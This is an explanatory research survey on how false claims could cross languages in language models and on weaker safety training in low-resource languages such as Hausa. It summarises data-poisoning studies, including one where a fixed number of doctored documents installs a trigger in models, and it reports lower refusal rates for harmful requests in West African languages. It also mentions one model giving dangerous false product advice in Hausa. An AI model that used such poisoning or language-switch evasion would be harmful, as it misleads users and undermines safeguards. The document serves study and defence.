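# Cross-lingual spread of claims in language models and safety gaps in low-resource languages

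## How a claim in one language could reach answers in another

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text in hundreds of languages. English supplies more of that text than any other language, and developers do most of their safety work in English. This raises the concern that a false claim published in one language may surface when a person questions the model in another. A second concern is that a model that refuses dangerous requests in English may comply with them in a language that has little text online. Researchers mostly study the two concerns separately, with different tests.

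Suppose a small news site publishes a false story, only in Hausa, that Nigeria's health ministry has withdrawn a malaria drug after it killed forty children in Kano State. More than 94 million people across West and Central Africa speak Hausa, according to *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark for speech translation. Some months later, a user who reads no Hausa asks a chatbot in English whether Nigeria has withdrawn a malaria drug because children died. The story can reach the answer through the model's training or through a live web search, but at several points along either route it can be lost.

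### The route through training

Training text starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away the best-known archive of this kind, and its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. A crawler can easily miss a Hausa site that few other sites link to. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English, and now asks speakers of other languages to send it the addresses of sites they know.

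Raw crawl text is full of menus, spam and duplicates, so developers use software to sort the pages by language, discard those that look like junk and remove copies. One public result of this filtering is FineWeb-2, a collection of over three trillion words in 1,868 pairings of language and script. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched it for state media in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. Language detectors make more mistakes on small languages and may file the malaria story under the wrong one. But these filters only check the form of a page, so if the false story is in fluent Hausa, it passes as easily as a true one.

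Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to better predict the next token. It doesn't keep the articles to consult later, so the malaria story can only slightly shift the odds of some words following others. A single article among trillions of tokens may have no usable effect, but a story that forty sites have copied in slightly different words has a larger one.

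At this stage, developers who want a model to handle a small language such as Hausa well may train it on the same text more than once. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) gave existing models a further round of the same kind of training on chosen documents, which researchers call continued pretraining. It had about 500 million tokens of Hausa and repeated them to reach about 1.07 billion, the same allotment as English, which has enough text to need no repetition. Under that recipe, a model would see the malaria story about twice.

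For the story to affect the model's answer to an English question, the model must also connect the Hausa sentences with the ministry, drug and place described in English text. Models do form such connections, or they could not translate. Only experiments can show how far a particular claim spreads through these connections.

A pretrained model does little except continue text. In post-training, developers train it to follow instructions and behave as they want by showing it good answers and rewarding outputs that people or other models prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that most safety training methods were developed around English and depend on large annotated datasets that few smaller languages have. Nobody writes training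 examples about something as specific as a malaria drug in Kano, in any language, so post-training can only change the model's general habits, such as whether it answers "I don't know" when it has little basis for an answer.

When the model is then asked the English question, it may reply that it knows of no such withdrawal, or it may repeat the story. It may also invent a withdrawal involving a different drug and a different state, which a tester could easily mistake for the spread of a claim from Hausa.

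### The route through live search

Many chatbots also search the web when a user asks something. In this process, called retrieval, the system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The malaria story could therefore appear in an answer as soon as a search engine has indexed it, even if the model was trained before the story was published.

Search systems can make it harder for a claim in Hausa to reach answers in English. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which multilingual search systems favoured documents in the language of the question, or in languages with a lot of text. A Hausa page should therefore rank below English pages when the question is in English. An invented event may be an exception. No English-language reporter covered it, so there may be no English page that addresses it, and the Hausa page may be the closest match.

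A document supplied to a model can change its answer considerably. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media before asking about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. Mistakes can also last longer when a model learns them in pretraining than when it finds them through search. If the publisher deletes the malaria story, search engines will eventually drop it, but a model that learned the story in pretraining will keep what it learned.

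### How little text a low-resource language has

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training, however many people speak it. Researchers often draw the line at 0.1% of Common Crawl. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) traces this convention through several safety papers. The share is a rough measure. An automatic detector assigns each HTML page a main language, and Common Crawl counts the page under that language, so a long article and a nearly empty page count the same.

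*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) gives the shares of the large languages, and *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) gives the shares of some small ones. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a machine-written report, covers a 2026 crawl and lists 122 language codes below 0.1% of pages. Its estimates of speakers are shaky, but its page shares come from Common Crawl's own statistics. Because the figures come from more than one crawl, only their orders of magnitude can be compared.

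| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Source |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | Wilson and colleagues |
| Russian | 6.5% | Wilson and colleagues |
| German | 5.7% | Wilson and colleagues |
| Arabic | 0.7% | Wilson and colleagues |
| Gujarati | 0.0127% | Keenable |
| Swahili | 0.0095% | *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* |
| Amharic | 0.0046% | Keenable |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* |

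In a crawl of 2.16 billion pages, these shares would come to roughly 900 million pages in English and 100,000 in Amharic, the native language of some 35 million people. Filtering does not remove this imbalance. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that all African languages together make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb-2, a filtered web dataset that excludes English, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%.

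On the available evidence, Hausa falls well below the low-resource cutoff. Fewer than 0.1% of websites use it, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains* (2026), which counts sites rather than pages. The two text collections that the *AfriqueLLM* team used for both Hausa and Swahili contained 0.5 billion tokens of Hausa and nearly 1.9 billion of Swahili. Swahili's status is disputed. It is plainly low-resource by its share of pages, but Onuoha and colleagues place it in a middle tier because developers looking for safety data have a wider choice of datasets in Swahili than in Hausa.

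### Data voids

Scarcity matters because it affects what else a reader or a model finds alongside a false claim. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's search engine Bing coined the term "data void" for this problem in May 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, danah boyd recalls that Golebiewski came up with the name because the two had noticed people building up web pages around novel terms, apparently to attract curious readers, with no single website to promote.

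Golebiewski and boyd's plainest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a search term for a corner of Texas with about 500 inhabitants. In February 2018 so few people searched for it on Bing that the handful of recorded queries were probably the researchers' own. Anyone who put up a page containing the name and did a little search-engine optimisation could have reached the first page of results, and fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead to a second page. Another void opened in November 2017, when a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that hardly anyone had written about. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had tied the town's name to "Antifa", and *Newsweek* ran a headline that repeated the link while attributing it to far-right media. Golebiewski and boyd doubt that deletion can fix a void, since new malicious material can fill the gap again unless somebody writes something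 better.

Their paper is about search terms. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, extends the idea to chatbots and to smaller languages, where a few unreliable publishers, such as Russia's Pravda network of websites, can shape an answer because chatbots have so little else to draw on. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI developers a product against false claims and so has an interest in the problem being large. The mechanism is still plausible. According to *Infini-News* (2026), which indexes Common Crawl's news archive, some low-resource languages alternate between months with a single usable publisher and months with none.

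A language with little text online can still cover some topics well. Hausa has serious news outlets, and state-funded ones alone supply 7% of its pages in FineWeb-2, nearly all from outlets that Li and colleagues classify as editorially independent. There would be real reporting in Hausa to answer a question about a national election. The malaria story spreads where the language has little text and nobody else has covered the topic.

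### Five questions

People who ask whether a false claim can "spread through AI" are usually asking several things at once. For the malaria story they are these:

1. Does the claim enter the training text? The crawler has to find the page and the filters have to keep it.
2. Does the model learn it? A page can sit in the training text and leave no usable trace.
3. Does it surface in the same language, when someone asks about the drug in Hausa?
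4. Does it surface in other languages, when someone asks in English?
5. Does safety training stop it? That depends on whether the training gave the model any reason to hold back from the claim, and a polite question about a drug withdrawal offers little.

A model may answer a question in Hausa poorly because it never learned the fact, or because it learned the fact but fails to retrieve it when asked in Hausa. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these causes by putting 100 questions about population and health statistics to eight models in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Each question was asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the British and American figures, average accuracy fell from about 50% in English to about 27% in Yorùbá, so the models had learned many figures that they failed to retrieve when asked in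 Yorùbá. On the Nigerian figures, average accuracy was only 20% even in English and 11% in Yorùbá, so most of the failure there came from never having learned the figures.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On the Nigerian questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English and 29% in Hausa, while Mistral Large 3 fell from 17% in English to 7% in Hausa. The team also let the models reply in English to questions in the Nigerian languages. This hardly helped (the largest gain was 1.9 points, for Yorùbá), and Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models lack the facts. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a model that replies in English still has to interpret the question in Yorùbá, and errors in doing so may account for some of the loss.

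These facts were true and scarce. False claims face the same obstacles, which is somewhat reassuring. A model that cannot transfer a British birth rate from English to Yorùbá may also fail to transfer the malaria story from Hausa to English.

### Refusing harm and rejecting falsehood

Strong safety training would not necessarily catch the malaria story. When a person asks how to make a nerve agent, the request itself is dangerous, and the model can understand what the person wants and decline without any information about recent events. The question about the malaria drug is harmless, so the person deserves an answer and a refusal would help nobody. To answer well, the model needs accurate information about what the ministry did, or must detect that it has only one unsupported report to go on.

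Tests of factual knowledge and tests of safety can score refusals in opposite ways. Afolabi and colleagues mark a refusal as a wrong answer on NaijaFacts, while Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, counts refusals of harmful requests as successes. Faruna found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of these requests in English but only 35–55% in four West African languages, including Hausa.

The ability to refuse harmful requests overlaps in places with the ability to avoid false claims. A chatbot that refuses to write a fake news report about the malaria drug also keeps a falsehood out of circulation, and Onuoha and colleagues count misinformation among the harms that safety datasets should cover. Lemofouet and colleagues review work by Inuwa-Dutse in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, working in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. Better refusal training might not have prevented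 this false and dangerous advice, because asking whether a product is safe is not a harmful request.

### What each kind of study can show

An audit of training text can show only that a claim was available for the model to learn. Consistency tests, which compare answers to the same question in several languages, detect disagreements but seldom reveal where a wrong answer came from. Experimenters who pretrain a model on invented facts, or add false news through continued pretraining, control what the model is trained on and can therefore show causation, but their conditions may help a claim spread more than the open web would. Researchers who trace real state media from training text to chatbot answers give up some of that control for realism. Tests of chatbots with web search record what users see but mix the effects of training and retrieval. Safety tests by language measure how often a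 model refuses harmful requests, and some researchers also study the model's internal signals. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the signals separating harmful from harmless requests in Hausa align only weakly with the English ones. This finding is relevant to whether a model would refuse a request about a nerve agent, but it doesn't show whether a claim about malaria would spread between languages.

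## What the web text of small languages contains

To count the false claims in a training collection, people would have to check millions of pages in languages that few fact-checkers read. Counting publishers is easier and shows who supplies enough of a language's text to influence what a model learns. Li and colleagues did this for state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They took 640 outlets from State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media, and collected every page from the outlets' websites that appears in FineWeb-2 or its English counterpart, FineWeb. They found 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half are repeats, mostly English pages that Common Crawl visited more than once.

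State Media Monitor grades each outlet on its funding, ownership and editorial control. Li and colleagues merged its seven grades into two, controlled and independent. The controlled group includes Qatar's Al Jazeera and, since 2025, Voice of America, as well as Russia's RT, so the label does not mean that an outlet's reporting is false.

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
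|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 0% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Russian has about 7 million state media pages, over 200 times as many as Uyghur's roughly 30,000, but it also has far more text from other sources. The Uyghur pages that don't come from controlled outlets come from ungraded ones. Even if all the ungraded outlets are independent, controlled outlets still supply about a tenth of all Uyghur pages in the collection.

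A high share can come from independent broadcasters, as it does in Hausa and Māori. The Māori pages match the output of New Zealand's public media. The Hausa pages must come mostly from abroad, because the whole dataset has only 323 non-English pages from Nigerian state outlets. Li and colleagues don't list the Hausa sources, but the BBC and Germany's Deutsche Welle both publish in Hausa.

Small languages do not always have much state media. In 18 of the 28 languages in the audit with fewer than 400,000 pages, including Kinyarwanda, Haitian Creole and Tatar, less than 1% of the pages come from state outlets. Some governments mainly use radio and television, which leave little text for a crawler to find.

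These are shares of all pages, including shops, hobby sites and scripture. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the share among news pages alone would be more informative, but they did not calculate it. That share, which is the one that matters for questions about current events, would have to be higher, and in Uyghur perhaps much higher.

### Why controlled outlets came to dominate in English

In the audit's crawl-by-crawl data for English, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The page counts suggest that this was mainly due to a fall in independent state media pages, rather than governments flooding the web. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the shares gives roughly 300,000 controlled pages in the first crawl and 350,000 in the last, while independent pages fell from about 470,000 to about 20,000.

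The change came in two steps. In late 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. From 2024, the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. They applied the 2025 grades to every year, which is a weakness because Voice of America's parent agency had only just moved from independent to controlled. The trend also appears with the 2022 grades, which show a rise from 33% to 82%.

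Publishers usually block crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and 500 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. At least one AI crawler was barred by 60.0% of the reputable sites and 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023. Between 40% and 50% of the reputable sites barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, compared with fewer than 5% of the misinformation sites.

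These publishers have good reasons to keep their work from companies that pay nothing for it. As a side effect, crawls lose careful reporting faster than bad reporting. FineWeb-2 stops in April 2024, so the table above mostly predates this loss. If the foreign broadcasters that write in Hausa also block crawlers, newer collections could lose much of their independent Hausa news. Government text could then make up a larger share of what remains, even if governments published no more than before.

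### Mislabelled and machine-translated pages

A few years ago, much of the text labelled as being in a small language was in another language or wasn't language at all. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues had 51 volunteers read samples of up to 100 lines from 205 single-language collections. The volunteers found no correct sentences in 15 of them. One of the sources was mC4, a large set of Common Crawl text in 101 languages. In mC4, 93% of sentences were sound when languages were weighted by size, but only 72% when they were weighted equally, so the bad text was concentrated in the small languages.

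Filters have improved since. To build the FineWeb-2 dataset, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*FineWeb2*, 2025) listed words that are common in each of about 1,900 languages and rare elsewhere, then counted the documents that contained none of them. In roughly a third of the languages, more than 10% of documents failed this test. Small languages closely related to a large one had the highest error rates, and text from the larger language sometimes made up over 90% of what the language detector had assigned to the smaller one. They then used the word lists to remove most of the misclassified documents.

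But the word lists can only clean up text that the language detector has already sorted, and FineWeb-2's detector, GlotLID, is still weak on ordinary web pages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent version on web text in 109 languages that volunteers, mostly native speakers, had labelled by hand. GlotLID scored 60.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed text and text assigned to the wrong language, compared with 94.2 on clean, professionally translated sentences. For many small languages, its developers had little training text except the Bible, and it tends to pick out religious text from a mixed crawl. In 70% of FineWeb-2's pairings of language and script, Bible and Wikipedia sites supply more than half of the documents. Most of those languages are far smaller than Hausa or Uyghur, and a model could learn little about this year's news, true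 or false, from such text.

Much of the remaining text is machine-translated. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) reports that 21.9% of documents in mC4's Yiddish portion are actually Hebrew and at least 29.8% appear to be machine-translated. The second figure counts only pages whose web addresses mark them as one of many automatic versions of a site, so it misses other machine translations. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined billions of sentences that exist online in more than one language. In the ten languages with the least text, these sentences existed in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten languages with the most. This suggests machine translation, since people rarely translate a page into eight languages by hand. The sentences that appeared in the most languages were also shorter and simpler.

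Wikipedia, which developers usually treat as a clean source, has the same problem. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations (*How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, MIT Technology Review, 2025).

Machine-translated pages make it harder to tell how a claim spread. If a model repeats an English falsehood when asked in Yiddish, the claim may have carried over from English text, or the training data may have included a machine-translated Yiddish page that contained it. The model's answer alone doesn't show which happened.

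### The same 10,000 pages in two languages

FineWeb-2 has about 100,000 pages in Chichewa, a language spoken in Malawi and neighbouring countries, and about 100 million in Indonesian. Suppose a publisher adds 10,000 pages to each and all of them pass the filters. That number is plausible, since New Zealand's public media have about 11,000 pages in Māori.

The 10,000 new pages make up 9.1% of the total 110,000 pages in Chichewa, but 0.01% of those in Indonesian. The publisher would need 10 million pages to reach the same share in Indonesian.

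The gap between the two languages changes when only pages on one topic are counted. Suppose one in a thousand existing pages mentions malaria, and all of the new pages do. Chichewa then has 100 older malaria pages and 10,000 new ones, so the publisher supplies 99% of the text on the subject. Indonesian has 100,000 older malaria pages, so the publisher supplies 9%, compared with 0.01% of all Indonesian pages. If the new pages describe an event that nobody else has written about, the publisher supplies all the text on it in both languages, regardless of their size.

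Developers of multilingual models usually train one model on all the languages together. In that mixture, the publisher's 10,000 Chichewa pages are as small a part as its 10,000 Indonesian ones. The Chichewa pages weigh more only if the developer repeats the scarce text, as *AfriqueLLM* did with Hausa. With four passes over the Chichewa text and one over the Indonesian, the model processes 40,000 Chichewa pages from the publisher, counting repeats, and 10,000 Indonesian ones.

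Removing duplicates has the opposite effect. Penedo and colleagues keep one copy of each group of near-identical pages in a language, so 10,000 copies of one article would be reduced to one. They also record the number of copies, and they found that training improved when they used that number to repeat some pages up to ten times. They did not repeat pages that had a huge number of copies.

### Number of documents or share of the text

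The figures for Uyghur and Belarusian are alarming only if share matters more than absolute number, and an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests it may not. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and added a fixed set of doctored documents to the training text. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the doctored documents were a much smaller share of its training text, but about the same number was enough to poison models of every size.

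The experiment tested triggers, though, not beliefs. A trigger is a phrase that makes an otherwise normal model behave oddly, in this case by producing gibberish. Nothing in the clean text shows what else should follow that phrase, so nothing works against the doctored documents. If a false claim is about a well-covered subject, every accurate page on that subject works against it.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied that competition. They gave existing models further training on true and false versions of 52 settled facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the proportion of false statements. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% when half were false, and passed 55% when at least 90% were. The balance between true and false statements seems to matter a great deal. But the amount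 of training stayed the same, so raising the proportion of false statements also raised their number, and the experiment can't fully separate the effects of proportion and number.

The best evidence that a fact's share of the training text matters comes from facts that had no rival version. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain frequency, the models learned almost none of them, however long the training ran. One small model, with 70 million parameters, was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still could not answer questions about them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, because a model lowers its overall error most by storing frequent information instead of rare facts.

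On this account a larger model can afford to store rarer facts. Gu and colleagues derive the relation

*f* ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1)

where *f* is the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact, *M* is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly errors on web text shrink as models grow. In their experiments the exponent α+1 came out at about 1.15. A model ten times larger can therefore learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

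This largely reconciles the two results. Souly and colleagues gave each model text in proportion to its size. A fixed set of documents is ten times rarer in the training text of a model ten times larger, but the threshold drops by slightly more than that, so the same documents should still be enough. Applying a formula from biographies to triggers is a stretch, and the match could be luck. Many developers now train small models on far more text for their size than Souly and colleagues used, and the formula implies that a fixed number of documents should have less effect on those models.

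Gu and colleagues also discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often, keeping the total amount of biographical text the same. The model's accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to 37%. By the same logic, a publisher should have much more effect with 10,000 pages that all make one claim than with 10,000 pages that each make a different one. The 30,000 state media pages in Uyghur cover thousands of subjects, and the audit does not show how often any single claim recurs in them.

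The known counts of how many documents it takes to instill a false belief come from further training on documents written for that purpose, with little or no other text mixed in. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a model typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each to take up a false fact, and more for wildly implausible ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model accepted 8% of 40 false facts after one document about each, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500. Most of the increase in the second study therefore came within the first 100 documents. The two studies scored belief differently, so their counts aren't directly comparable.

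A publisher's advantage in a small language therefore seems to depend less on its share of all pages than on how little other text the model has about the claim, in any language. Even if Belarusian state media make up a large part of Belarusian text, they may not determine a model's answers about a subject that the English and Russian press cover heavily. In a data void, such as a local event that only Belarusian state media report, even a modest number of pages might be enough to determine the answer.

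Counting how often a model repeats the exact claim can also understate what it has absorbed. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) trained models on false posts that said 183 people had been charged with deliberately lighting fires, when the true figure was 24. Later in training, the models answered 183 in only 3 of 48 replies, down from 22, but the numbers they gave instead were still far too high. Checked against cut-offs of 50 and 100, both above the true figure, their answers fell on the wrong side 86 times out of 96, up from 78. Models trained on neutral text were wrong 68 times, so the false posts explain only part of the error.

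## Do models give the same answer in every language?

A model that has learned a false claim about malaria from Hausa pages may not repeat it when asked in English. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of transfer by testing whether models give consistent answers about undisputed facts across languages. Such facts are a reasonable stand-in for false claims, since nothing in pretraining marks a statement as true or false.

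### Scoring agreement

Testers begin with parallel questions, a single set translated into every language. The simplest score is the overlap between correct answers, which is the number of questions a model gets right in both of two languages divided by the number it gets right in at least one. If a model gets eight of ten questions right in English, five in Hausa and four in both, it gets nine right in at least one language, so the overlap is 4/9, or 44%.

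This score ignores the case that matters most for misinformation, where a model gives the same wrong answer in both languages. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, proposed a measure that counts shared mistakes as agreement, and named it RankC. The tester gives the model a list of candidate answers and ranks them by the probability that the model assigns to each. For a question with *N* candidates, the agreement between two languages is

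*w*₁ × P@1 + *w*₂ × P@2 + … + *w*_N × P@N, where *w*_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + … + e^0)

P@j is the share of the top *j* candidates that the two rankings have in common. The weights *w*_j shrink quickly as *j* grows, so agreement at the top counts most. RankC is the weighted sum of the P@j values, averaged over all questions.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a model asked to name the original language of *The Godfather*. It ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian when the question is in English, but Italian, Russian, English when it is in Spanish.

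| *j* | Top *j* when asked in English | Top *j* when asked in Spanish | P@j | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | Italian | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | Italian, Russian | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | all three | all three | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The total is 0.88, although the model is wrong in both languages. If it had ranked English first and Italian second when asked in Spanish, the score would have dropped to 0.33.

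RankC scores are hard to interpret without the number of candidate answers, because two unrelated rankings would score about 16% on average with ten candidates and about 38% with four. Qi and colleagues tested several models on nearly 6,800 questions in 17 languages, with about ten candidates per question. The average score was 25% for BLOOM-3b, an open multilingual model, and 32% for two others. A model whose first choices always matched across languages would have scored at least 63%, so BLOOM-3b was closer to chance than to full agreement on first choices.

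People don't give chatbots a list of candidate answers, so later researchers have also scored freely written answers. These can also be scored wrongly. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked a small BLOOM model in Chinese which continent Vinson Massif is on. It answered South America instead of Antarctica. The two names start with the same token in Chinese, so a test that checked only the first token would have marked the answer correct.

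### Agreement without spread

Even perfect agreement between languages would not show that a claim had spread from one to another. A model may name the capital of France correctly in English and Swahili because its training text contained the fact in both languages, perhaps through machine translation.

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, tried to get around this with facts that are well covered in only one language. They picked Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages. Google's Gemini model wrote a question about each article and translated it into the other 11 languages, and people checked the results, which left 384 questions. One of the German articles is about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. A model that can name him when asked in Korean has probably carried the fact over from German.

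ECLeKTic has two scores. The overall score is the share of all test items that a model gets right both in the item's language and in the original language of the article. The transfer score counts only the facts that the model gets right in the article's language. Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model in the original test, scored about 42% overall and 65% on transfer. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score shows that it could recall about 64% of the facts in the article's language. It got roughly a third of those wrong when asked in another language. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 2.8% overall and 23.5% on transfer.

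Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly strong hints. Its overall score was 34.5% with no hint, 41.4% when the prompt named the language of the article, 47.4% when it also included the article's title, and 94.3% when they supplied the relevant passage in its original language. The model could translate a fact once it had the text, so most of its errors came from failing to recall the fact from training. A claim that a search engine fetches should therefore cross languages much more easily than one the model learned in training, at least if no other document contradicts it. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when two documents conflict, models tend to follow the one in the language of the question.

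Wikipedia is an imperfect guide to what a model has learned. A fact with no article in Japanese may still appear on Japanese fan sites or machine-translated pages, which makes transfer look better than it is. The transfer score can also understate transfer. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in any language does equally well in all of them, but its transfer score is only 50%, because it fails in the second language on half the questions it gets right in the first.

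To correct for this, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, asked each question ten times per language. They plotted success in the other languages against success in the article's own language and fitted a straight line through zero. The slope, their Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score, is 1 when a model does as well in the other languages as in the article's own. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B answered 25.4% of ECLeKTic questions correctly outside the article's own language, compared with 18.0% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, but both had a HAT score of about 0.82. The larger model had learned more facts and carried over about the same proportion of them to other languages.

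Bajpai and colleagues also report the newest ECLeKTic results, from June 2026. Gemini 3 Flash had the best HAT scores overall, ahead of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test predates the leading models of late 2026. Across all 20 models, newer ones did not have clearly better HAT scores on ECLeKTic. By contrast, the median score of the better recent models reached 0.97 on a set of maths problems and 0.93 on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Models now reason nearly as well in other languages as in English, but they still often lose local facts, the kind of fact in a story about a drug withdrawal in Kano State.

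### Script, region and names

Models transfer facts more easily between languages that share a script. In tests by Bajpai and colleagues, the average HAT score on ECLeKTic was 79% between languages with the same script and 62% between languages with different scripts. Script made almost no difference on the maths problems. Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro could recall in Indonesian every fact it could recall in German, an unrelated language that also uses the Latin alphabet. It could recall in Japanese only 23.5% of the facts it could recall in Portuguese.

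How well facts carry over also depends on the direction. The same model carried over an average of 79% of facts from Hindi to other languages, but only 60% from other languages to Hindi. If other languages with less text behave like Hindi, a false claim may spread from them more easily than an English correction spreads to them, but this is a guess based on one language and one model.

*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) tested whether models complete English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" with the same words when the name is replaced with its equivalent in one of 52 other languages. Agreement was lower when the other language belonged to a different family, came from outside Europe or used a non-Latin script. Script mattered most in Llama models, which have the same basic design as most chatbots.

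Agreement between languages also varied across the stack of layers that makes up a language model, where each layer revises the internal state it receives from the one below. In a small Llama model, agreement for dissimilar languages fell steadily from layer to layer. In a larger one, it recovered from the middle layers onwards, then hit a bottleneck in the last layer. This bottleneck may be why larger models were only slightly more consistent.

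The effect of script could come from shared spelling. Qi and colleagues found that the number of tokens two languages shared was the best predictor of their consistency, ahead of language family and geography. They concluded that facts may spread through shared pieces of words. For example, when they asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian. The two languages are closely related, but these questions had few tokens in common. Ai and colleagues found evidence that shared tokens don't fully explain consistency. They compared two similar models, one with about 250,000 distinct tokens and one with about 900,000. A model with more tokens splits fewer words into pieces that several languages share, so if facts spread only through those pieces, the second model should have been less consistent, but it was slightly more consistent.

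Models' ability to match names across languages could reconcile these findings, because the name of a person or place is easy to match when the languages spell it the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 models in 17 languages on 2,619 facts, such as the capital of a country. They also asked each model to translate the names in those facts. The better a model translated the subject's name between two languages, the more often it recalled the fact correctly in both, with correlations above 0.7.

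Liu and colleagues also report that more than 99% of the facts that the most multilingual models recalled in both languages had matching names. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted names as matching if the model got any one of four translations right, and the larger multilingual models did so for almost every fact, including those they recalled inconsistently. The rare cases in which all four translations failed are stronger evidence. In those cases, models recalled the fact in both languages less than 10% of the time, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had learned even these few facts separately in each language.

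The best evidence that names affect consistency comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues added the English name in brackets after the original one. Consistency rose from 39% to 55% in OLMo-2 13B, a model trained mainly on English, and from 78% to 83% in the more multilingual Gemma 3 12B.

Hausa writers mostly use the Latin alphabet and spell Kano as English writers do, so the malaria story should be more likely to reach English than a similar story in Uyghur, which most of its speakers write in Arabic script. The model would still have to match the Hausa name of the health ministry with the English one. Neither ECLeKTic nor the test by Liu and colleagues includes Hausa, so it is unknown how well models do this.

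### How models recall a fact in another language

The leading account of what happens inside a model comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M as the models answered factual questions in various languages. They used the logit lens, which shows what words a model would produce from its internal state if it stopped at a given layer.

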